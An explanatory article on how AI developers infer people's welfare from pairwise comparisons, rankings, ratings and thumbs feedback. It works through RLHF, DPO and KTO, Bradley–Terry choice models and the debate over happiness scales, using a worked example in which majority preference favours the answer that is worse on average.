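# Learning human welfare from rankings, ratings and binary choices in AI systems

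## What does a system need to know about people's welfare, and what does it observe?

Developers of AI systems that talk with the public use human feedback to shape how those systems answer. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Before further training, they often follow requests badly. So the developer shows people some of the model's answers, asks which they prefer or how good they find them, and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer people favoured. The finished model serves a very large number of people, who want different things from it. Serving them well requires some idea of their welfare, meaning how well things go for each of them. Nobody can observe welfare directly, so developers rely on people's choices, scores and clicks.

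*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which most people prefer the answer that is worse on average. Everyone values answer 1 at 0.5. For 90% of people, answer 2 is worth 1, so they slightly prefer it. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive, and for them it is worth −10. The average value of answer 2 is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, compared with 0.5 for answer 1.

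Now suppose the developer asks randomly chosen people which answer they prefer. People sometimes choose the answer they value less, especially when they value the two almost equally. Under the usual model of these errors, someone in the majority picks answer 2 about 62% of the time, and someone in the minority almost never picks it. Answer 2 therefore wins about 0.9 × 0.62, or 56%, of the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that 56% more precise.

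### Utility, order and intensity

The figures 0.5, 1 and −10 are utilities, numbers that represent how good an option is for one person. An option's average utility is the mean of its utilities for everyone affected, which economists and philosophers also call utilitarian welfare. The people in the example have heterogeneity, meaning real differences in their utilities, unlike noise, which is mistakes and inconsistency in a single person's answers.

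A comparison gives ordinal information, which shows which option is better for someone but not by how much. Average utility depends on cardinal information, which includes the size of the difference. Each member of the minority loses 10.5 from answer 2, and each member of the majority gains 0.5. The loss is 21 times the gain, but the majority is only nine times as numerous, so answer 2 has the lower average utility. If answer 2 had been worth −3 to the minority instead of −10, its average utility would have been 0.6 and it would have been the better answer. Yet the developer sees only its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins across the population, which would have risen only from 56.0% to 56.3%.

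The strength of a preference matters even when only one person's preferences count. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts (the requests users type), with a single developer's preferences in mind. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on the other two by 0.2 each. B therefore wins on two of the three prompts, although A is better overall by a wide margin. When many people are involved, someone must also judge whether a gain to one person is larger than a loss to another.

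### The signals

Pairwise choice is the standard signal. An annotator, meaning a person whose comparisons or ratings help to train a system, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The data includes only the prompt, both answers and the winner, so a slight preference is recorded the same way as a strong one. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, with options such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they then use this rating in training as a margin between the two answers' scores or as a label between 0 and 1. The rating adds information to the ranking but doesn't measure the size of the preference, because nobody has settled how many slight improvements add up to a significant one.

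A ranking puts several answers in order. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the model InstructGPT. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Ranking more answers is more work for the annotator and gives the developer more information per prompt, but each pair still shows only which answer the annotator ranked higher.

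Ratings attach a score to a single answer, often from 1 to 5. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes coarser ratings that use class labels such as "good", "okay" and "bad". A rating depends on the annotator's habits in using the scale as well as the quality of the answer, so the difference between two scores isn't a reliable measure of how much better one answer is. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on relative orderings as common practice, with ratings often kept as accompanying data.

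A thumbs up or down is a two-value rating that users can choose to give an answer they received. It doesn't compare that answer with another, and the data leave out users who pressed neither button. Companies do train on these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update, released and withdrawn in April of that year, for which the company had added thumbs data from ChatGPT as a training signal. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, without specifying whether people or AI models supplied the preferences. It adds that chats users rate with the thumbs buttons may also be used for training.

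Clicks and other traces of use record what someone did, such as opening a link, copying a passage or coming back the next day, but the developer has to guess what the act meant. When OpenAI tries out a new model on a small number of users before launch, it looks at usage patterns alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports an experiment with finer traces, annotators' mouse movements and gaze. A statistical model used these traces and features of the text to predict the score from 1 to 5 that an annotator gave to a single answer, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores. The scores themselves may be part of the problem, since annotators rarely changed their score within a session, and the researchers suspected that some people simply score higher than others.

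### From choices to numbers

To get from choices to utilities a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the methods in this field start from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their utilities:

P(2 over 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u₂ − u₁)))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the person's utilities for the two answers, and β is choice sensitivity, or how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. For a member of the majority in the example, with β = 1, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, and the probability is 1/1.607, or about 0.62. For a member of the minority, the difference is −10.5 and the chance of choosing answer 2 is about 3 in 100,000. If two options have equal utility, the person chooses each with probability one half. Adding the same amount to both of a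 person's utilities doesn't change any choice probability, because the probabilities depend only on the difference.

A developer can use the formula in reverse to infer utility differences from win rates. If one person were asked many times and chose answer 2 in 62% of cases, the developer could infer that answer 2's utility for that person is 0.5 higher than the other answer's.

### How the feedback trains the model

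Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this inference to everybody's answers at once. It has three steps, which usually come after the model has been trained to imitate good answers written by people.

1. The developer collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts for this step.
2. The developer fits one reward model, a learned function that gives every answer to every prompt a single score. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.
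3. The developer trains the language model to give answers that score highly, under a KL limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far the model's probabilities of giving various answers have moved from those of its starting version, the reference policy. Training maximises the average score minus λ times this divergence. (Many papers write β for the weight λ, which has nothing to do with choice sensitivity.)

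*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the limit. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those annotators judged, and without a limit the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The best solution under the limit makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability times e^(score/λ), so a small λ allows large changes.

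In the 90/10 example, a win rate of 56% corresponds to a single score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), about 0.24, in favour of answer 2, although the true average utility of answer 1 is 0.6 higher. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, average utility is 0.2 before training. With λ = 1, training raises the share of answer 2 to 56%. With λ = 0.1, it raises the share to about 92%, and average utility falls to about −0.05, even though the training followed the procedure correctly.

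Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best solution to score each answer as λ times the change in its log probability. It then adjusts the language model until these implied scores fit the recorded comparisons.

Companies now train their systems on more than comparisons. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. The problem of the 56% still applies to the signals that come from people's preferences.

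### Disagreement as noise

The example goes wrong in the second step, where one score has to represent everybody. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this step, which is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noisy observations of one common truth. Under that assumption, a 56% win rate means that answer 2 is slightly better for everyone and that people often misjudge so small a difference. In a population where every member valued answer 2 at 0.24 more than answer 1, this would be true, and answer 2 would be the right choice. But that population would produce the same win rate and the same fitted scores as the 90/10 population.

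The assumption is worse for some tasks than for others. Halpern and colleagues grant that these methods have worked well where evaluators largely agree. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences. They also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were used in training, so the contractors evidently resembled one another. But OpenAI had selected them with a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's annotators and researchers.

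Such a test would also miss the problem in the 90/10 case, because a reward model that ranks answer 2 first predicts 56% of the choices correctly, and no single score could predict more. When people's preferences differ, fitting one score in effect pools them by a rule that resembles the Borda count, an old voting method, more than an average of utilities.

### Why the average comes first

Calling answer 1 better assumes that average utility is the right measure. Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for starting with the average. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's utilities, so each person's utilities include an unknown constant. A rule for combining people's utilities should not depend on these constants, because no amount of choice data can determine them. A rule that judges each answer by the utility of whoever fares worst under it does depend on them. In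 the example, it favours answer 1, whose lowest utility is 0.5, over answer 2, whose lowest is −10. Adding 20 to both of the minority's utilities changes nobody's choice probabilities, but it raises answer 2's lowest utility to 1 and leaves answer 1's at 0.5, so the rule now favours answer 2. The difference between the averages stays at 0.6 whatever constant is added to both of a person's utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities are stable in this way. They argue that unequal weights would need a strong justification, and equal weights give the average.

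The proof allows each person's utility scale to have a different zero point but treats the unit as the same for everyone, which is a substantial assumption about comparisons between people. It also shows what choice data can support, but not what is fair. A government that cares most about its worst-off citizens has a reason to look for better data before it gives up that aim. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Average utility is one of several welfare functions, which are rules for combining individual utilities into one measure. It serves as the first yardstick because it counts everyone equally and uses the intensities of preference that comparisons leave out.

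## How much can one person's choices reveal about the strength of their preferences?

Average utility depends on how much each person gains or loses, so a developer has to learn those amounts. The simplest case is one person who will answer as many questions as the developer likes. There is no disagreement between people in this case, so whatever stays unknown is due to the limits of choices as evidence.

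### Choices without errors

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and prefers answer A to answer B and B to C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.9 and −50. Any increasing transformation of the utilities, meaning any change that keeps them in the same order, predicts the same choices. Even a full ranking of a thousand answers therefore doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one to another, and asking again doesn't help, because the person will rank them the same way.

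A person's ranking of outcomes is enough to pick the best answer for them if the developer knows what each answer will lead to, but not if the outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe one always leads to an outcome worth 0, and the risky one leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 5, the risky action is worth −2.5 on average, so the safe one is better. If the win is worth 15, the risky action is worth 2.5 on average, so it is better. The person ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the developer can't tell which action is better from error-free choices between outcomes.

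### What inconsistency adds

Real people are inconsistent, and their inconsistency is informative. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the utility difference between two options:

u₂ − u₁ = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of repeated choices in which the person picks option 2. With β = 1, a choice rate of 73% implies a difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and a rate of 88% implies ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. So if someone picks B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, A's advantage over C is about twice B's.

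However often a person chooses, their choices can't reveal whether a constant has been added to all their utilities, because the formula uses only differences between utilities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) presents the result that, for sequences of events, the complete set of choice probabilities determines the value of every sequence up to an added constant if β is known. If β is unknown, the scale of the utilities is unknown too. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the rates of 73% and 88% show that one difference is twice the other but not that either is large. Neither unknown matters when choosing for one person, because adding a constant or changing the scale doesn't affect which option or gamble is best. The scale matters when someone has to weigh this person's gains against another's.

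A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the strength of their preferences than one who doesn't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but warn that it relies heavily on the exact structure of the errors and on unlimited data. For example, someone whose attention lapses in 10% of choices, whatever the options are, picks the better option 90% of the time in every pair, so their errors don't show how strongly they prefer it.

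### The choice of error law

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an error law in which each option produces a momentary impression that fluctuates around a fixed value, and the person picks the option that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the fluctuations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for every option. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of picking A rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people pick it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Writing the weight as e^(βu) gives the Bradley–Terry model for pairs.

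The two laws give similar answers for moderate preferences and different ones for strong preferences:

| Choice rate | Difference with logistic errors | Difference with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The columns use different units, so only ratios within a column are comparable. Going from 73% to 88% multiplies the difference by 2.00 under logistic errors and by 1.92 under normal errors. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by 1.50 and 1.33, respectively.

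A person's choices could show which error distribution is right if the same distribution held for every pair. Suppose they pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Logistic errors then predict that they pick A over C 88% of the time, and normal errors predict 89%. Detecting that gap would take thousands of repetitions by the same person.

If the errors may take any form, choices don't even reveal which option a person prefers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this a well-known but rarely stated fact. Suppose that 60% of the time option x seems better to someone by 1 unit, and the other 40% of the time y seems better by 4. The average advantage of x is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so y is better on average, yet the person picks x 60% of the time. Both laws in the table exclude this case by assuming symmetric errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also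 cite a study of risky choices whose result depended on the assumption about errors. With equally variable errors, the data favoured alternatives to the standard theory of choice under risk, but when the variability could differ between choices, the alternatives did no better than the standard theory. To address the problem, they propose recording how long people take to choose.

The Bradley–Terry model has some empirical basis despite these results. Experiments on perception have repeatedly found that people make fewer mistakes as the difference between two stimuli grows, and studies of preference have found the same pattern. The evidence that the error rate falls is strong, but a developer who wants ratios of utility differences needs to know exactly how the error rate depends on the size of the difference.

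### People who never switch

Strong preferences are also hard to measure, because errors become too rare to count. If someone picks the same option every time, the formula gives an infinite difference, and the developer can infer only a lower bound. If the person's true rate of choosing that option were under 74%, the chance of ten identical choices out of ten would be below 5%, so with β = 1 the difference is probably at least 1.05. A hundred identical choices out of a hundred would raise that bound only to about 3.5.

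That bound is too low to determine which answer has the higher average utility in the 90/10 example, where answer 2 offends a minority. For each member of the minority, answer 2 is worth 10.5 less than answer 1. A developer who asked one of them 100 times would almost certainly see 100 choices of answer 1, but could infer only that the difference is at least 3.5. If it were exactly 3.5, answer 2 would be worth −3 to the minority and would have the higher average utility. The two answers tie when answer 2 is worth −4 to the minority. Ruling out −4 and all higher values would take about 270 consecutive choices of answer 1, even if the developer knew the error law and β.

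People often give the same answer each time a choice is repeated. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each of various snacks to a reference chocolate bar. Twenty-six of them never changed their answer about either of two snacks, M&M's and Fruit Snacks. Some people may remember and repeat their earlier answers, in which case ten answers provide little more information than one.

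### Errors from hard comparisons

So far we have treated errors as a sign that two options are close in utility, but people also make mistakes because options are hard to compare. Si gives the example of buying a laptop. A buyer can easily choose between two laptops that differ only in colour, even if they care little about colour. The choice is hard when the laptops have different brands, operating systems, speeds and storage, even if one is much better for the buyer.

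A model can include this by dividing the utility difference by a difficulty, c, that depends on the pair. With logistic errors, a difference of 1 and a difficulty of 1 give a choice rate of 73%, and so do a difference of 3 and a difficulty of 3. Someone who assumes that every 73% reflects a difference of 1 would underestimate the utility lost by a mistake by a factor of three when the difference is actually 3. Two long language model answers that differ in accuracy, tone and detail look more like the second pair of laptops than the first.

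Choice rates can sometimes reveal that some comparisons are harder than others. If all pairs are equally easy, and someone usually picks A over B and B over C, they must pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C. The snack experiment seems to break this rule. Participants picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time, perhaps because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Si shows that differences between people explain the figures just as well. If 58% of people rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, and most people prefer KitKat to M&M's, the same rates appear even if nobody makes a mistake.

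Si tested this more widely. In the snack data, 41.8% of sets of three options break the rule if one imaginary person stands for the whole group. Keeping that single person but letting difficulty vary freely between pairs reduces this to 4.0%. Letting people differ, with every comparison equally easy, reduces it to zero. In a second experiment, on which of two distorted images looks more like an original, the corresponding figures are 29.8%, 0.9% and 0.1%. For up to five options, the model with differing people permits fewer patterns than the model with free difficulty, so flexibility doesn't explain its better fit.

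So varying difficulty isn't needed to explain these pooled data. It may still be common within each person, but the data can't show whether it is, because participants saw each pair of snacks only once and the public image data don't record who gave which answer. If one person's repeated choices broke the rule, differences between people could not be the reason. But testing that requires many repetitions of every pair, which researchers can rarely collect.

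### Choices between gambles

The classical way to measure the strength of preferences uses choices between gambles and doesn't depend on errors. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences meet four conditions, outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, rank them consistently, and have preferences that don't jump suddenly as probabilities change. The fourth condition, independence, is that mixing the same third gamble into two others in equal proportion doesn't change which one the person prefers. The person's preferences then determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit. Cubing the utilities, for instance, would keep the outcomes in the same order but imply different choices between some gambles.

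Take a member of the offended minority again, and add an answer 3 that is worth 1 to them. Offer a choice between answer 1 for certain, worth 0.5, and a gamble that gives answer 3 with probability p and answer 2 otherwise. The person is indifferent when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 0.5

which gives p = 10.5/11, or about 95.5%. If answer 2 were worth −3, the point of indifference would be 87.5%. The two cases, which were hard to separate in 100 plain choices, are now eight percentage points apart.

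People's choices between gambles are noisy too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee let people take or refuse bets. The researchers assumed that people were indifferent between taking and refusing a bet if they took it about half the time, and calculated utilities from those bets. In the remaining choices, people didn't always pick the option with the higher calculated utility, but they did so more often as the difference in utility grew.

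The independence condition is less secure, because many people violate it in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be larger than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities fit both.

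Even when all the conditions hold, the resulting number may not measure welfare. A cautious member of the minority might demand a 98% chance of answer 3 before accepting the gamble. The calculation would then put answer 2 at −24, although answer 2 may harm this person no more than it harms someone who accepts at 95.5%. Dislike of risk and fear of a bad outcome have the same effect on the choice, and more choices between gambles cannot separate them. The risks someone will run to avoid an outcome are still evidence of how much it matters to them, but turning that evidence into an amount of welfare requires another assumption.

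### What finite data can guarantee

Most of these results assume unlimited data. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study what happens as the number of choices grows. They assume only that the person picks the option they prefer more than half the time, which is much weaker than assuming that errors follow a logistic or normal distribution. They offer the person randomly drawn pairs and select, from a specified class of possible preferences, the one that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. As the choices accumulate, the selected preference converges to the true one.

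The guarantee holds only if the random pairs cover the whole range of options and almost never leave the person indifferent. The class of preferences must exclude broad regions of indifference, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. The class must also be closed, so that a sequence of permitted preferences can't converge to a forbidden one. Without closure, the estimated preferences can fit every recorded choice and still approach indifference between all options as the developer collects more data.

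The estimates converge to a preference, which only ranks the options. That ranking also contains intensities if the options include gambles and the person maximises expected utility. A developer can then recover utilities up to a shift and a scale without knowing the probabilities of the person's mistakes, but this may take a very large number of choices. For gambles over three prizes, with mistakes that become more frequent as two gambles get closer in utility, halving the permitted error in the estimated utilities multiplies the sample size in Chambers and colleagues' guarantee by 2²⁰, or about a million. This is a worst-case upper bound, and a real person might need to answer far fewer questions.

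## Do ratings and thumbs up or down say more than comparisons?

When someone prefers one answer to another, both could still be good or both bad. A rating or a thumbs up applies to a single answer, so it seems to supply this missing information. Economists who study happiness have argued at length about what such scores mean, because surveys ask people to rate their lives on a similar scale.

### Thresholds

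The usual model of a rating, the ordered-response model, starts from a hidden quantity, such as how much someone likes an answer. The person divides the range of this quantity into intervals at certain thresholds and reports the interval the answer falls in. For example, someone with thresholds at 0 and 2 gives a 1 to anything below 0, a 2 to anything between 0 and 2, and a 3 to anything above 2. A thumbs up or down needs only one threshold.

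A rating records only which interval the answer's utility falls in, not where in that interval it falls. In the 90/10 example, answer 1 is worth 0.5 to everyone, and answer 2 is worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. Suppose everyone gives a thumbs up to any answer worth more than 0, without errors. Answer 1 then gets 100% thumbs up and answer 2 gets 90%, so the answer with the higher average utility comes out ahead, which it did not do under comparisons. But if people gave a thumbs up only to answers worth more than 0.75, answer 1 would get none and answer 2 would still get 90%. And if answer 2 were worth −3 to the minority, it would have the higher average utility, yet people with a threshold of 0 would give the same ratings as before. A five-point scale separates −3 from −10 only if the person has a threshold between them.

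As with choices, inconsistency adds information. If errors are logistic, the chance that someone rates an answer k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(τₖ − u)))

where τₖ is the threshold above category k, and u and β are utility and sensitivity as before. The log odds are β(τₖ − u), so subtracting one answer's log odds from another's removes the threshold and leaves β times the utility difference. If someone rates answer A 3 or lower half the time, and answer B 3 or lower 27% of the time, then with β = 1 answer B is worth about 1 more. Repeated ratings therefore reveal differences in much the same way as repeated comparisons, and they rely just as heavily on the error law. They do allow a partial check of that law, because the difference should come out the same at every threshold.

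### Relabelling the scale

Anyone who averages ratings assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same. Suppose 40% of people give option A a 1 and 60% give it a 3, while everyone gives option B a 2. A has the higher average, 2.2 to 2.0. But if ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are really worth 0, 2.5 and 3, B has the higher average, 2.5 to 1.8. Replacing B with A moves 40% of people from 2 down to 1 and 60% from 2 up to 3, so A leads only if the step from 1 to 2 is worth less than 1.5 times the step from 2 to 3.

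Some rankings stay the same under any relabelling. If the 40% had rated A 2 instead of 1, nobody would have rated it below B, and A would lead whatever values the categories were given. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give the general condition. Relabelling can't reverse a ranking if the same option has the smaller share of ratings at or below every cut-off. The original example fails this test because A has more ratings than B at or below 1 (40% against none) but fewer at or below 2 (40% against 100%).

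Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, make a broader argument about the hidden quantity behind the ratings. Researchers comparing the average happiness of two groups often assume that happiness follows a normal distribution in each. Bond and Lang show that rescaling happiness can then reverse the ranking of the averages unless the two variances are exactly equal. Suppose happiness, h, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1.44 in group B. A is happier on average. But if happiness is measured as e^h, which stretches the top of the scale, the average is e^(mean + variance/2), or 2.72 for A and 2.77 for B, so B is happier. People would tick the same boxes on either scale, because the thresholds between boxes are stretched too, so collecting more ratings cannot determine which scale is right.

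The argument also applies to two answers with different spreads of opinion. Variances estimated from large samples are almost never equal, so under the normal model some transformation nearly always reverses the result. Bond and Lang also tested whether the averages could be ranked without assuming a particular distribution. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, their tests rejected the conditions for doing so.

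### How unequal the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik reply that many of these reversals require implausible assumptions about how people use the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, replacing each score h with e^h makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. A reversal can be easier to produce with only three categories. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as national income per person rose. Average happiness fell slightly when the answers were scored 1, 2 and 3, but it would have risen if the gap between the lowest two answers were more than 2.11 times the gap between the highest two. Kaiser and Vendrik accept that people might use the scale that way, but they found no relabelling that made the rise statistically significant.

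Later experiments measured how people space the steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, surveyed 1,268 people in the UK about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They told a random half to treat the steps as equal and compared the two halves' answers. They also had participants rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and later give the actual figures, and asked some of them to show with sliders how far apart the steps felt. They summarised the results by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal steps and 1 for a scale with a single jump. The four estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, although they differed on which steps were larger.

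By this measure, the labels 0, 2.5 and 3 in the example score 0.67, far outside the range that people seem to use. But B overtakes A once the score passes 0.20. Kaiser and Lepinteur call scores up to 0.15 plausible and up to 0.30 marginal, so A's lead is fairly safe but not certain. It's less safe than that, because their evidence comes from a scale with 11 categories, and Kaiser and Vendrik report larger departures from equal steps on scales with as few as three.

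Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,513 estimates from 72 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change direction under some relabelling, but only 18% could under a plausible one. Plausible relabelling could reverse almost none of the papers' main results that were significant at the 5% level. Effect sizes were much less robust. The estimated harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income could vary tenfold under plausible relabelling. This matters for average utility, which depends on the sizes of gains and losses.

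Researchers also disagree about differences within a category. Bond and Lang's model lets people in the same category differ without limit. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such differences speculative, because nobody observes the differences. Kaiser and Lepinteur support them with data. Asking people for a more precise position within their chosen category hardly changed the estimates. This is a good reply for life satisfaction, but a weaker one for an answer that a few people find deeply offensive. If the lowest category contains both −3 and −10, the ratings don't show the difference that decides which answer is better.

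### People who use the scale differently

People don't all use the same thresholds, although everything so far assumes they do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. When different people rate different answers, an answer can get a higher score just because a more generous annotator rated it.

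A common correction subtracts each person's average score and divides by the spread of their scores. This removes differences in how generously people score and how readily they use extreme scores, but it also removes real differences in how strongly they feel. If each person in the 90/10 example rates only the two answers and gives them different scores, the corrected scores are +1 and −1. Averaging them amounts to a majority vote, which answer 2 wins.

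Researchers can instead get outside information from anchoring questions, in which everyone rates the same reference case, and then read each person's other ratings relative to it. Suppose one annotator gives both an answer and the reference answer a 4, while another gives the answer a 3 and the reference a 2. The second annotator has the more favourable opinion of the answer despite the lower score, because they rated it above the reference and the first rated it level. Gary King and colleagues developed this method for surveys in 2004, using short descriptions of imaginary people. It works only if each person uses the same thresholds for the reference case as for everything else, and everyone sees the reference case as equally good.

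The requirement that everyone values the reference case equally is hard to meet when people have different preferences. If a developer used answer 2 as the anchor, the minority's low ratings of it would look like strict scoring, and the correction would raise their other scores. A reference with a measurable value, such as a person's height, avoids this, but the developer must then assume that people rate answers the way they rate heights. Either correction also needs records of who gave each rating. PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models, includes them.

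### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of language model answers agree. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers or called them equal. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

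Most of the disagreement involved ties:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner under both methods | 27.3% |
| A tie under both | 13.3% |
| A tie under one, a winner under the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Coarse rating categories lose information, since annotators who compared the answers directly picked a winner in 67% of the pairs with equal ratings. Some disagreement would have occurred even with a single method. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point where only one side called a tie. They also found that answers were closer in perceived quality in pairs where the two methods gave inconsistent results, and suggest that annotators then give different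 weight to qualities such as accuracy and coherence.

More recent studies fit this pattern. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators judged which of two captions matched its image better. The majority choice always agreed with the order of existing ratings, but many of the pairs were far apart in quality, which made the task easy. In the study of visual quality, comparisons produced more consistent rankings than ratings did. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for ratings. Greater agreement makes comparisons better for finding an order, but it doesn't show whether they capture intensity. Comparisons also have their own biases, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, describes them as more prone than single scores to favour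 long answers or those in a particular position.

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of feedback, using judgements from GPT‑3.5‑Turbo, an OpenAI language model, instead of people, and had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these answers with those of a reference model, the answers picked by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and those picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, against 33.9% for answers picked at random. When people rated the answers instead, comparisons lost their advantage. Training on ratings raised the win rate by 5 percentage points and training on comparisons raised it by 4.3. So a developer who tests only with comparisons may conclude that comparisons are the better training signal partly because the test resembles the training.

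### Training on good and bad answers

Thumbs up or down ratings don't usually come in pairs, so DPO can't use them directly. In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains models on single answers marked good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes by how far they are from a reference point and are less sensitive to changes further from it.

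KTO gives each answer the same implied score as DPO, based on the change in its log probability. Call this score s, and call the average score of the answers the model currently gives z. Training then maximises the average of these values:

- for an answer marked good, w₊ / (1 + e^(−(s − z)))
- for an answer marked bad, w₋ / (1 + e^(s − z))

The first value grows as the model makes the answer more likely, and the second grows as the model makes it less likely. The developer chooses the weights w₊ and w₋, often to compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Both curves flatten far from z, so an answer whose probability has already moved a long way has little influence on further training. This limits the damage from mistaken marks, but it also weakens the correction when the model has become much more likely to give an answer that users mark as bad.

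If a share p of people mark an answer good, and z stays fixed, training makes the answer more likely when p × w₊ is greater than (1 − p) × w₋. With equal weights, this happens when more than half of the marks are good. In the 90/10 example with a thumbs threshold of 0, KTO therefore promotes both answers relative to others the model might give. For KTO to suppress answer 2, the developer would have to weight a thumbs down more than nine times as heavily as a thumbs up, and the developer can't tell from the thumbs whether that weighting is right.

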